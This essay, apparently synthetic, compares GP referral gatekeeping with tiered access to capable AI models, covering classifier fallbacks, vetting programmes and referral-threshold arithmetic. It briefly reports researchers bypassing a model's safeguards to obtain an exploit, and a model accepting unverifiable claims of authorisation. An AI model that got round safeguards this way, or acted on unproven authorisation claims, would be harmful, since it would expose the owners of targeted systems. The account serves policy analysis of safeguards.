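# General practice referral as a model for tiered access to high-capability AI

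## Gatekeeping in general practice and the proposal to copy it

A general practitioner (GP) is the doctor patients see first, for any kind of health problem. In the United Kingdom and many other countries, patients generally need a GP's referral to see a specialist, a rule called gatekeeping. Under this rule, GPs treat most complaints themselves and identify the few that need someone with more specialised training or equipment.

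Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also need to sort requests, because some of the help their most capable models can give a chemist or a security engineer would be dangerous if given to a poisoner or a criminal hacker. An AI service could copy general practice by having a general model answer routine requests and pass the risky ones to specialised systems under tighter control. Britain has more than a century of experience with referral, which researchers have studied at length, while tiered access to AI is only a few years old.

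### What a GP does

WONCA Europe, the association of European family doctors, publishes a standard definition of the job. The current edition, *The European Definition of General Practice / Family Medicine* (Allen, Gay and colleagues, 2023), lists twelve characteristics of the discipline. The GP is normally the first doctor a patient meets and deals with every kind of health problem in patients of any age or sex. The GP sees illness early, while it is still "undifferentiated", meaning that the symptoms do not yet form a recognisable disease. The GP also follows patients for years and keeps a record of each consultation, so the patient's history is already available when a new complaint arises.

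Another item on the list is that a GP's decisions depend on how common each illness is in the community. Brain tumours very rarely cause the headaches a GP sees, but they cause far more of those a neurosurgeon sees, because other doctors have already sorted the neurosurgeon's patients. A GP who sent every patient with a headache for a scan, as a neurosurgeon would, would do a lot of harm and find few tumours. Allen and colleagues therefore say that GPs have a duty to protect patients from unnecessary screening, tests and treatment.

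A referral is a GP's request that a specialist examine or treat a patient. In Norway, where every resident has a regular GP, specialist care begins with the GP's decision to refer, according to *Typologies in GPs' referral practice*. The paper also describes GPs as under pressure from patients who demand referrals, yet uneasy about making unnecessary ones. Information should pass both ways between GP and specialist, and in Australia the specialist reports back to the GP. *Striving towards integrated people-centred health services* calls the GP a broker who helps patients find their way among specialists, as well as a gatekeeper. It adds that many GPs do this without systematic information about how good the specialists are.

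*Rethinking primary care's gatekeeper role* (Greenfield, Foley and Majeed, 2016) defines gatekeeping as the GP's role in authorising access to specialists, hospital care and diagnostic tests.

### Why gatekeeping arose

Greenfield and colleagues attribute gatekeeping to a shortage of specialists and a wish to control spending. Forrest (2003), in *Primary care gatekeeping and referrals*, also finds that it emerged in countries with scarce medical resources, and adds that the public accepts a gatekeeper more readily when the scarcity is obvious.

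British history bears this out. Victorian hospitals treated outpatients for free. Annual outpatient attendances at the London Hospital rose from about 1,000 in the 1800s to about 220,000 in the 1900s (the first decade of each century), and by then a consultation lasted a minute or less. GPs in poor districts, who lived on fees of sixpence or a shilling, lost their patients to the hospitals, and many went bankrupt. With the backing of the British Medical Association, GPs campaigned for hospitals to see only outpatients who brought a doctor's letter. The rule relieved the hospitals, but its main purpose was to protect GPs' income.

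Economists give another reason to retain gatekeeping. Specialists know far more than patients about which treatments are worth having, and could use that advantage to create demand for their own services. *Shared decision making between patient and GP about referrals from primary care* explains that a GP, who knows more than the patient, can restrain the specialist.

American insurers, by contrast, introduced gatekeeping as an innovation in managed care, in a country with plenty of specialists. Forrest reports that patients in American health plans with gatekeepers were still twice as likely to be referred as patients in Britain. The presence of gatekeepers is therefore a poor guide to how many patients are referred, which seems to depend heavily on how much specialist care is available.

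### Countries with and without a gate

The European Observatory on Health Systems and Policies' *Health care outside hospital* describes a spectrum of health systems, from extensive gatekeeping to direct access. Systems with direct access tend to offer more choice and quicker appointments with specialists. The UK is near the strict end, and the Netherlands and Denmark also require a referral for most specialist care. Greenfield and colleagues found that even in England, some local health authorities let patients go directly to physiotherapists, eye services or antenatal clinics.

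Austria has no gatekeeping, which is why Hoffmann, George and colleagues (2019) used it as a test case in *The influence of general practitioners on access points to health care*. In 2005, France gave patients a financial incentive to see a "preferred doctor" before any specialist but left them free to skip that step. Germany may soon introduce gatekeeping. DEGAM, the German society of general practice, complains of unregulated direct access to specialists in its position paper *Primärversorgung* (2026). The health minister, Carsten Linnemann, now wants publicly insured patients to get a referral or pay the specialist themselves. Knauth (2026), in *Generell Überweisung zu Fachärzten nötig*, gives 2030 as the earliest date and mentions exceptions for eye doctors and gynaecologists. The plan drew heavy criticism before a bill existed, as the Stuttgarter Zeitung reported in *Viel Kritik an Strafgebühr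 für unnötige Facharztbesuche* (2026).

Gatekeeping is widely used in OECD countries. The OECD's *Incentivising patient pathways in outpatient care* (2026) lists three factors that can influence its impact: whether there are enough GPs, how the system pays them, and whether patients can bypass them. Researchers still disagree about the effects on health and cost, although Imperial College London's *Impact of GP gatekeeping on quality of care, health outcomes* associates gatekeeping with lower use of specialists.

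### The arithmetic of referral

An invented example shows how to measure a gatekeeper's performance. Suppose 1,000 patients see their GPs with the same symptom, and 30 of them have cancer. The GPs refer 250 patients, of whom 24 have cancer.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred | 24 | 226 | 250 |
| Not referred | 6 | 744 | 750 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all these patients who have cancer, 30 in 1,000 or 3%. The conversion rate, which statisticians call the positive predictive value, is the share of referred patients who have cancer, 24 in 250 or 9.6%. The detection rate, which they call sensitivity, is the share of patients with cancer whom the GPs referred, 24 in 30 or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of patients without cancer whom the GPs referred, 226 in 970 or about 23%.

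The GPs found 24 cancers among the 250 patients they referred, a conversion rate of 9.6%. Nine out of ten referred patients did not have the disease, but picking 250 patients at random would have found only seven or eight cancers. Among the 750 patients the GPs did not refer, six had cancer, a risk of 0.8% compared with 3% before the referral decision. Those six were missed because the GPs did not refer everybody, and the conversion rate does not count them.

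The four measures are connected. If *s* is the sensitivity, *f* the false-positive rate and *b* the base rate, then

conversion rate = (*s* × *b*) / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

With the numbers above, the conversion rate is 0.024 divided by (0.024 + 0.226), or about 10%. The rate falls when the condition is rarer, even if the GPs are just as skilled. If only 3 in 1,000 of their patients had cancer, they would still find 80% of the cancers, but the conversion rate would drop to about 1%.

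England publishes figures for its urgent pathway for suspected cancer, which aims to get patients to a specialist within two weeks. Smith, Sansom and colleagues (2021) tracked a decade of these figures in *Trends and variation in urgent referrals for suspected cancer 2009/2010–2019/2020*. Referrals rose from about 0.9 million a year to 2.4 million. The conversion rate, which is the share of referrals that led to a cancer diagnosis, fell from 10.8% to 6.6%. The detection rate, which is the share of treated cancers that were referred through the pathway, rose from 42.3% to 53.5%. In the final year, roughly 2.2 million urgent referrals ended without a cancer diagnosis, and nearly half of the cancers that hospitals treated had not been referred through the pathway.

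The English detection rate is not directly comparable with the 80% in the invented example, because its denominator is all new cancer cases treated. Those cases include people who arrived as emergencies or by other routes, some of whom may never have taken a symptom to a GP. *Cancer detection via primary care urgent referral and association with practice characteristics* (Round, Ashworth and colleagues, 2021) uses the same two measures for individual practices. Neither measure gives a false-positive rate, which would require counting the patients who had a symptom, were not referred and did not have cancer.

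The averages also hide that the same GPs, working under the same rule, do much better with some diseases than with others. For urological cancers, Smith and colleagues report a conversion rate of 15.7% and a detection rate of 65%. For tumours of the brain and nervous system, the figures are 0.9% and 3.3%, because the early symptoms are ordinary and GPs have no test for these tumours.

### The proposal for AI

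In the simplest form of the AI proposal, a person sends a request to a general model, and either that model or a separate check running alongside it estimates how likely the request is to lead to serious harm. If the risk is low, the general model answers. If not, the service escalates the request to a more capable or more specialised system under tighter restrictions. For example, the general model would help someone fix a fault on their own website, and they would never notice the arrangement. A request for working code to break into a hospital's network would go to the restricted system, which would first establish who the person is and whether the hospital has hired them to test its defences.

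Parts of this proposal already exist. Some developers keep certain capabilities for customers whose identity and purpose they have checked. The closest published design comes from medicine. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) recommends a ladder of language models for handling clinical documents. Cheap models route the material, mid-range models screen it, and the most capable models handle only the ambiguous or risky cases. Human reviewers come last, because false alarms sent to them straight from a mid-range model would soon swamp them. As in the overcrowded Victorian hospital, the aim is to save money and attention. The design does not restrict the top model on the grounds that it is dangerous.

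Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, start from the danger a system poses. They propose three tiers: open systems for learning, systems for research and development whose users register as capability rises, and frontier systems for vetted organisations only. A system goes in the highest tier that any of four criteria indicates: its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its declared use and safety record. A developer therefore could not move a powerful model into the open tier by labelling it educational. The scheme restricts access to specialist systems, but it sorts systems and users in advance and has no equivalent of the GP, a general model that looks at a request and decides whether to pass it on.

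No one appears to have compared GP referral with tiered access to AI. The newsletter article *Too potent to ship* comes closest, with an analogy to Schedule II drugs, which under US law have accepted medical uses and a high potential for abuse. The comparison with referral is therefore an inference from two separate literatures, and the medical researchers collected their evidence without AI in mind.

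### What would have to be true

The comparison holds only if the general model stands between most users and the dangerous capability, as the GP stands between most patients and the hospital. This is doubtful when developers publish a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work. Toh and Jain point out that once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can no longer monitor use, revoke access or repair a fault in those copies. Careful gatekeeping on one company's service does little if people can download an equally capable model.

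The general model would also have to recognise serious cases from what it sees at first contact, and their rarity makes this difficult. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 requests in every million seek help with something seriously harmful, and that a model performs as well as the GPs in the table. It would escalate 80 of the 100, along with about 233,000 harmless requests. To reach the GPs' conversion rate of 9.6% at the same sensitivity, it could escalate only about one harmless request in 1,330, whereas the GPs referred nearly one healthy patient in four. The model may also have only a few lines of text from a stranger to go on, while a GP can examine the patient, order a blood test or look up ten years of notes.

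After a referral, specialists can use scans and biopsies to sort the 24 patients with cancer from the 226 without it. A more capable model is better at answering a request, but not necessarily at judging the person who made it. Tiered access would need identity checks, evidence of purpose and perhaps human review for that. Without them, escalation would give the most powerful model to the people most likely to misuse it. Sicker patients should get more help, but escalating AI requests only makes sense when the same request is legitimate from some people and dangerous from others.

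The medical figures for sensitivity probably overstate how well a model would detect people planning an attack. The figures come from patients who want their GP to find their cancer and mostly tell the truth about their symptoms, whereas a person planning an attack will word requests to avoid detection.

Finally, someone would have to identify the missed cases. The six patients with cancer whom the GPs did not refer are usually diagnosed eventually, in an emergency department or another clinic. England can calculate a detection rate only because a national register counts them. An AI company can calculate a conversion rate by reviewing the requests it escalated, but it may never learn about a harmful request that its general model misclassified as routine and answered.

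## How AI developers restrict access now

An AI developer can keep a dangerous capability away from most people by checking each request or by vetting customers. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, does both. It sells one model under two names. Claude Fable is open to anyone and has strict checks on requests, while Claude Mythos has looser checks and is only for vetted customers.

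### From Mythos Preview to Fable

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations that protect critical software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The model was exceptionally good at finding vulnerabilities (flaws that let attackers into a computer system) and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of those flaws). Anthropic wanted to give defenders time to repair their software before attackers got similar models, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The company later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. It acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing such a model.

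A public version followed on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners and Fable 5 to everyone else.

The two differ only in their safeguards, chiefly their safety classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and outputs for possible misuse. Anthropic gave Fable 5 classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a rival. When a classifier flags a request, Fable does not answer it. At launch, the request went instead to a fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, which was then Anthropic's next most capable model.

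Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. This figure corresponds to a GP's referral rate, the share of consultations that end in a referral. It does not measure how many flagged sessions involved misuse (the conversion rate) or how much of the misuse the classifiers caught (the detection rate). At the same illustrative base rate as before, 100 seriously harmful cases per million, only about one flagged session in 500 would be harmful even if the classifiers caught every case. Anthropic acknowledged that it had set the classifiers cautiously and that harmless requests would sometimes trigger them.

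The average also depends on the mix of requests. At launch, Fable passed most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, so a virologist would have met the fallback far more often than a tax accountant. Anthropic later revised the biology safeguards and substantially reduced false positives.

### What happens to a flagged request

The newer Opus models, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, have their own fallbacks, which Anthropic explains in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. The classifiers check each request together with everything else the model reads, including the user's files and web search results, so a harmless question can cause a fallback because of a document the user attached.

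If a classifier flags a request for an exploit, for example, the service reruns the request on Opus 4.8 and labels the answer with that model's name. The rest of the conversation stays with Opus 4.8 unless the user switches back. Switching back may not help, because the original request is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may also refuse to answer. The user can then reword the request or, if the work is legitimate, apply to a verification programme.

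Some flagged requests never reach another model. Opus 5 and 5.5 block attempts to extract their internal reasoning. When software developers connect their own programs to Claude, a flagged request stops unless they have set up a fallback. If people using Anthropic's apps turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses until they decide what to do.

The choice of weaker model depends on the subject, and Anthropic seems to pick the best model it considers safe enough for each. Opus 5.5 passes flagged requests about virology, toxicology or molecular design to Opus 5, which has no biology fallback because Anthropic considers it less capable of the long research projects that could lead to serious harm. Both models pass flagged cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8. Fable 5.2, the current version, also sends flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to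 Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

### Versions 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) confirms that they have identical weights. Because the new model was better at hacking, Anthropic widened the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that it deliberately blocks. It also improved the classifiers enough that Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though they were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. Anthropic also let all users search source code for vulnerabilities.

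Version 5.2 followed on 9 November with the same division between the two names. Fable and Mythos now cost the same, starting at $8 per million input tokens (the word fragments a model processes) and $40 per million output tokens. A shortage of specialists was one reason for gatekeeping in medicine, but an answer from Mythos uses no scarcer resource than one from Fable. The only reason to restrict Mythos is therefore the danger of misuse.

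Fable's safeguards seem to hinder ordinary scientific work only slightly. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. On CVE Rediscovery, a cybersecurity test, Anthropic reports a score of 89.6% for Mythos 5.2 but none for Fable 5.2. With its safeguards removed, Opus 5.5 scores 81.3% on the same test. A weaker model can therefore still be very capable at hacking, which explains why Opus 5.5 needs a fallback too.

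### Who gets fewer safeguards

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two programmes through which organisations can apply for access to Mythos 5.2. One of them, the Life Sciences Verification Program, is for organisations doing legitimate biological or medical research, which can use the models for their own research and development. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, it concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. But the same abilities are useful in medicine. Mythos 5 could predict how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a harmless virus used in gene therapy, a skill that might also help someone design a dangerous virus.

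When Anthropic first planned access for biologists in June, it intended to lift the safeguards on biology and chemistry but keep those on cybersecurity. A cancer researcher, for example, would get more help with proteins but not with breaking into a network.

At first, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program only reduced the safeguards on Opus and the smaller Sonnet models for security teams working on systems they had permission to protect. On 6 October, Anthropic added Mythos 5.1 and divided the programme into three tiers, so that teams could apply for the level of access that suited their work. All three tiers include the most capable models, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the tiers are called Defense, Red Team and Specialized, and that the new programme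 absorbed Project Glasswing. (A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to test it.) Applicants have to show who they are and what they do. Anthropic has since added Mythos 5.2.

Verified customers accept closer monitoring in exchange for fewer filters, an arrangement that LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) presents as central to Anthropic's program. Anthropic also keeps most Fable and Mythos users' prompts and answers for 30 days to check for misuse.

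Developers have good reason to check credentials before a conversation starts instead of leaving this to the model. A user can type that a hospital has hired them to test its network without offering any proof. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation that it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI started a similar programme on 5 February 2026, two months before Project Glasswing. It reasoned in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that the wording of a request often does not reveal its purpose. Someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in code may want to repair the code or attack it. OpenAI therefore decided to rely partly on the user's identity and record.

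The pilot created three levels of access to OpenAI's models. Ordinary users had a model trained to refuse clearly malicious requests, and classifiers monitored their use for suspicious activity. Users with trusted access met fewer obstacles in risky but legitimate security work. Researchers and teams who needed still more capable or permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only programme. Even trusted users were not allowed to steal data, create malware or test systems without authorisation. By June, according to Axios, OpenAI was reserving unrestricted cyber capabilities for vetted researchers, government bodies and corporate partners. It has since produced GPT-6 Cyber, which Anthropic includes in its published comparisons.

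In April 2025, Google also restricted access to Sec-Gemini v1, an experimental cybersecurity model, offering it to selected organisations and professionals for research. It is working with Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards.

These programmes give the developers a good deal of power over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that a security firm's competitive position now depends partly on whether an AI company will let it use the best models. A British GP has no product to sell to the patients he or she refers, whereas an AI developer makes both the general model and the restricted one, decides who may use the restricted one, and earns money from both.

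OpenAI had already introduced something closer to a medical referral in 2025, with a system that recognised difficult cases and passed them to a model better able to handle them. That September, it announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those in which a user showed signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, which spends longer working through a problem before it answers. This would happen whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI said it was doing this because reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently.

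However, the comparison with the restricted systems is limited. The reasoning model was not secret or dangerous, and many users could select it themselves. The person in distress stood to benefit from a better answer, as a patient benefits from seeing a specialist. OpenAI did not have to consider whether a more capable model would make the user more dangerous to other people.

### Referral goes up and fallback goes down

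When a Fable classifier flags a request as possible misuse, the service sends it to a less capable model. Like GP referral, this picks out a small number of serious cases from a large number of harmless ones, but a GP who cannot settle a case sends the patient to a doctor who knows more about it.

Medical referral and AI access differ in who is at risk. A surgeon's skill reduces the risk to a patient with a suspicious lump, whereas a more skilful answer to a hacker who asks for an exploit increases the risk to the owners of the computers it targets. A service that knows nothing about a user except that they made a suspicious request therefore has good reason to offer less help.

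Unlike a GP referral, a fallback has no second stage in which an expert can correct a mistake. If a classifier wrongly flags a programmer's harmless request, the programmer simply gets a weaker answer. A patient whom a GP refers unnecessarily may lose a day's work and worry for two weeks, but a specialist then examines them and finds nothing wrong.

Missed cases also have different consequences. A patient with cancer whose GP fails to refer them gets too little skilled help, whereas an attacker whom a classifier misses gets the full help of the most capable model on general sale.

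Anthropic argues that falling back to an answer from Opus is much better for the user than refusing, and this seems right for most harmless requests. Someone with a routine question about a security bug may not notice much difference in the answer. Because false positives do less harm under fallback than under refusal, a developer can tolerate more of them.

Anthropic also sells a product that does send difficult work to the restricted model. Since 21 August, Claude Enterprise customers have been able to use Mythos through Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's own code for vulnerabilities and lists them, each with a severity rating and a suggested repair. A person must approve every repair. Customers cannot ask Mythos to write an exploit, because the tool does not let them give the model other instructions. Anthropic regards this as much less risky than direct access, and is working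 with security companies to build Mythos into their products in the same way.

Claude Security gives ordinary businesses some of the benefit of Mythos without giving them the model itself. A medical laboratory works similarly, since a GP sends in a blood sample and gets back a report, but neither the GP nor the patient operates the analyser. Claude Security is still not a referral, because the customer chooses this single-purpose tool directly, and no general model assesses the request and routes it to Mythos.

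### A referral follows the case, and verification follows the person

A GP refers a patient for a particular problem. Someone with chest pain may be referred to a cardiologist, but that referral does not entitle them to see a dermatologist about a rash, and it normally ends when the cardiologist discharges them. They return to the GP with their next complaint. Fable's classifiers are similar to a GP in that they assess requests as they arrive.

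Under the verification programmes, Anthropic approves an organisation, and the organisation's staff can then send any number of requests under looser safeguards. This resembles a doctor's licence to prescribe dangerous drugs more than a referral, because the licensing body checks the doctor once and does not examine each patient the doctor prescribes to.

Checking the person has advantages over checking each request. A security team may need help with hundreds of suspicious-looking tasks in a week, and the model would be useless to them if each task needed separate approval. Developers can also learn things from an identity document or an employer's confirmation that they cannot learn from the text of a request.

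The disadvantage is that a mistake in vetting affects everything the customer does afterwards. A GP who misjudges a consultation makes a mistake about one problem, but a developer that approves a dishonest company can let it make thousands of requests under reduced safeguards. A criminal who steals an approved employee's account can do the same. Approval is also weak evidence that a particular job is legitimate, since an employee of an honest security firm can use the model to read a former partner's messages.

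Verification also excludes people who have a good reason for access but weak credentials. Any patient can get a referral if their symptoms justify it, regardless of profession or institution. A hobbyist who has found a dangerous flaw in a popular program may have as good a reason to use Mythos as a large security company, but will find it harder to prove their identity and work. The programmes mostly serve organisations, and a person without one has to use the fallback.

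| Arrangement | What the decision is about | What happens to the request |
|---|---|---|
| GP referral | The patient's problem | It goes to a more skilled doctor |
| Fallback in Fable | The request | It goes to a less capable model |
| OpenAI's 2025 routing | The conversation | It goes to a model that reasons for longer |
| Verification programmes | The customer and the field of work | It goes to a highly capable model with fewer safeguards |
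| Claude Security | The customer and one fixed task | Mythos handles it and returns a report |

In practice, checking cases and checking people overlap somewhat. The programmes relax safeguards in one field at a time, the tiers of the Cyber Verification Program distinguish between kinds of security work, and monitoring continues after approval. Anthropic is also refining its ordinary classifiers to take account of "account trust signals". Two people might then get different treatment for the same request even if neither has joined a programme, much as a GP interprets a symptom in light of what they know about the patient.

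Even so, no arrangement in the table does everything the proposal for tiered access requires. Fable's classifiers assess individual requests but send suspicious ones to a less capable model. The verification programmes give access to greater capability, but they decide who gets it before anyone has seen the request. A legitimate researcher whose question triggers a fallback cannot have that one question passed up to Mythos, and has to apply to a programme, wait for a decision and ask again.

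### The government closes the gate

Three days after the launch of Fable 5, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw it. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to deny Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to foreign nationals, including those living in the United States.

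Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everybody because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes this as the first time a government's intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model. The suspension also showed that a rule about who may use a model is workable only if the developer knows who its users are. Anthropic knew its Glasswing partners, but it did not know the nationality of its ordinary subscribers.

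People disagreed about how serious the failure was. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit. It concluded that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work inside the safety margin. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but comparing other models is a sensible test, because restricting access achieves little when people can get the same help elsewhere.

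Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also produced more false positives in ordinary coding and debugging. On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reported that Mythos was still available only to selected organisations in the United States. Access for vetted users, who were supposed to have the most, therefore depended on where they were based, while the public version was on sale around the world.

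US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick described his department's work with Anthropic as an effort to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic promised to give government partners early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, so the partners can test the models and their safeguards before a broad release. It also promised to tell officials promptly about significant jailbreaks and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It had already been consulting the government about which organisations should receive Mythos.

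The government has not always wanted tighter safeguards. In February, the Pentagon asked for a version of Anthropic's model without the restrictions that prevented its use for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", which stopped the Defense Department and its partners from using its products. Within five months, another part of the government had restricted Anthropic's models because their safeguards had a gap.

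Health ministries also influence access to specialists through budgets and referral rules, but they do not normally decide which patients a hospital may see. The June order was more like a regulator taking a drug off the market while its maker investigates a fault, so that patients who need the drug lose it along with those who might misuse it.

### The November pause

Anthropic has since voluntarily paused general releases of new frontier models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and said it would last until the company's filters against misuse had improved. Fable 5.2 remains on sale because the pause applies only to new models.

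A developer that doubts its classifiers can widen their safety margin, which produces more false positives, or withhold the model from the public. Anthropic widened the margin for Fable 5 but has now chosen to withhold its successors. Until the pause ends, Anthropic can release new frontier models only to selected customers, as it did with Mythos Preview in April.

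## Setting the threshold for referral

A GP can rarely be sure that a patient has cancer, so GPs need a referral threshold, the probability of cancer above which a referral is worthwhile. If the threshold is too high, patients with cancer wait too long for a diagnosis, and if it is too low, specialists spend their time on healthy people. An AI developer similarly has to decide how suspicious a request must look before a classifier blocks it.

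### The threshold rule

The American doctors Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer set out the standard method in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They wanted to know when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain, but the same reasoning works for referral. It uses three quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the patient has the disease.
- *B* is the benefit of referring a patient who has the disease, compared with not referring them.
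- *C* is the cost of referring a patient who does not have the disease, compared with not referring them.

*B* and *C* must be in the same units, such as years of healthy life. A GP who refers the patient has a probability *p* of producing the benefit *B* and a probability 1 − *p* of incurring the cost *C*. On average, referral does more good than harm when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives *p* × *B* > *C* − *p* × *C*. Adding *p* × *C* to both sides gives *p* × (*B* + *C*) > *C*, and dividing by *B* + *C* gives the threshold, *p*∗:

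*p*∗ = *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If the benefit and the cost are equal, the GP should refer when the disease is more likely than not. If the benefit is nine times the cost, the threshold falls to 10%, and if it is 99 times the cost, to 1%. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the same formula as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the benefit and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who is not ill. This form makes it easier to see that only the ratio matters. A GP therefore has to judge how many needless referrals would be as bad as one missed cancer, but does not have to put a value on the missed cancer itself.

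Pauker and Kassirer also considered the case where a test is available, which has two thresholds. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. Testing is worthwhile only between the two, where the result could change the decision. An urgent cancer referral mainly leads to tests, so its threshold corresponds to the lower one and can be far below the certainty a surgeon would want before operating.

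Doctors have not used the model widely. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that the thresholds it produces often seem implausible compared with what doctors do. One reason is that people may not give equal weight to harm from a disease and harm from its treatment. They therefore add a factor for the patient's values. For a patient who minds harm from the treatment twice as much as harm from the disease, the threshold doubles.

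### England's 3% rule

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England. Its *Suspected cancer* (NG12, 2015) recommends urgent referral for adults whose symptoms carry a cancer risk of about 3% or more. The guideline committee compared published risks with the 3% figure and produced a list of symptoms, often with a minimum age, so GPs do not have to estimate the risk themselves. For example, a GP should urgently refer anyone aged 40 or over who is coughing up blood for no known reason.

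The previous guideline, from 2005, had no single threshold. The risks behind its recommendations varied widely, and few were below 5%. The 2015 committee wanted more patients to get an early diagnosis, so it chose a lower figure and applied it to all adult cancers.

To make such a list, the committee needed to know how often patients who see a GP with each symptom turn out to have cancer. GPs cannot learn this from experience, because a full-time GP sees only about one new case a year of each of the four most common cancers. *The CAPER studies* (Hamilton, 2009) describes five studies that measured the risks from GPs' records. Following patients forward from their first symptom would have required an impossibly large study, so the researchers started with people who had cancer and looked back through their records for earlier symptoms.

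Researchers found 247 patients with lung cancer in Exeter and matched each with five people without the disease who were of the same age and sex and from the same practice. They then coded everything in both groups' records for the two years before the diagnosis. GPs had written these notes before anyone knew who had cancer, so patients' later memories could not distort the results.

Of the patients with lung cancer, 20% had told their GP that they were coughing up blood, compared with 1.5% of the others. The likelihood ratio was therefore about 13, meaning that the symptom was about 13 times as common in people with lung cancer. The background risk of lung cancer was 0.18%, or odds of about 0.0018 to 1. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives about 0.024 to 1, and Hamilton puts the risk for a patient who coughs up blood at 2.4%.

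Coughing up blood carried a 2.4% risk of lung cancer, and rectal bleeding carried the same risk of bowel cancer, while a new headache carried only a 0.1% risk of a brain tumour. On these estimates, even coughing up blood falls below NICE's 3% threshold for referral, but NICE also had other studies to draw on.

Many patients with cancer never have a symptom that reaches the threshold for referral. Cough was the most common symptom of lung cancer, reported by 65% of patients, but so many other people have coughs that the likelihood ratio was only 2. Most people with bowel cancer had neither rectal bleeding nor severe anaemia. Hamilton describes their symptoms as "low-risk-but-not-no-risk". Lowering the threshold enough to include them would also mean referring many healthy people.

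Electronic records have since allowed researchers to follow patients forward in time. *Cancer incidence and competing mortality risk following 15 presenting symptoms* used the national cancer registry to find out which patients developed cancer after consulting English GPs about any of 15 symptoms. However, Moore, Price and colleagues (2021) warn in *The impact of changing risk thresholds on the number of people* that counting only coded entries can miss up to 30% of patients with vague symptoms such as abdominal pain.

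NICE made some exceptions to the 3% rule, and most of them fit the formula. Children have more years of life to gain from a cure, which makes *B* larger. The committee therefore accepted a lower threshold for them, although it did not specify a figure. It also accepted lower thresholds for tests that GPs can order themselves, such as blood tests and chest X-rays, because these cost less than a specialist appointment.

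The committee also considered setting different thresholds for cancers with a poor prognosis, but decided against it because, for many of them, there was no evidence that earlier diagnosis would help. Strictly, that is a reason to set a higher threshold for those cancers, because *B* is small when earlier diagnosis makes little difference.

NICE still uses the 3% figure. In April 2026, it added a rule for people aged 60 and over who have lost more than 5% of their body weight within six months for no known reason, after a single well-conducted study found that their risk was at least 3%.

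### How many needless referrals equal a missed cancer

Rearranging the formula shows what a threshold implies about the relative importance of the two mistakes:

*B*/*C* = (1 − *p*∗) / *p*∗.

With a threshold of 3%, this is 0.97 divided by 0.03, or about 32. A GP who follows the rule therefore acts as though failing to refer one patient with cancer were as bad as referring 32 patients without it.

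| Threshold | Needless referrals that equal one missed case |
|---|---|
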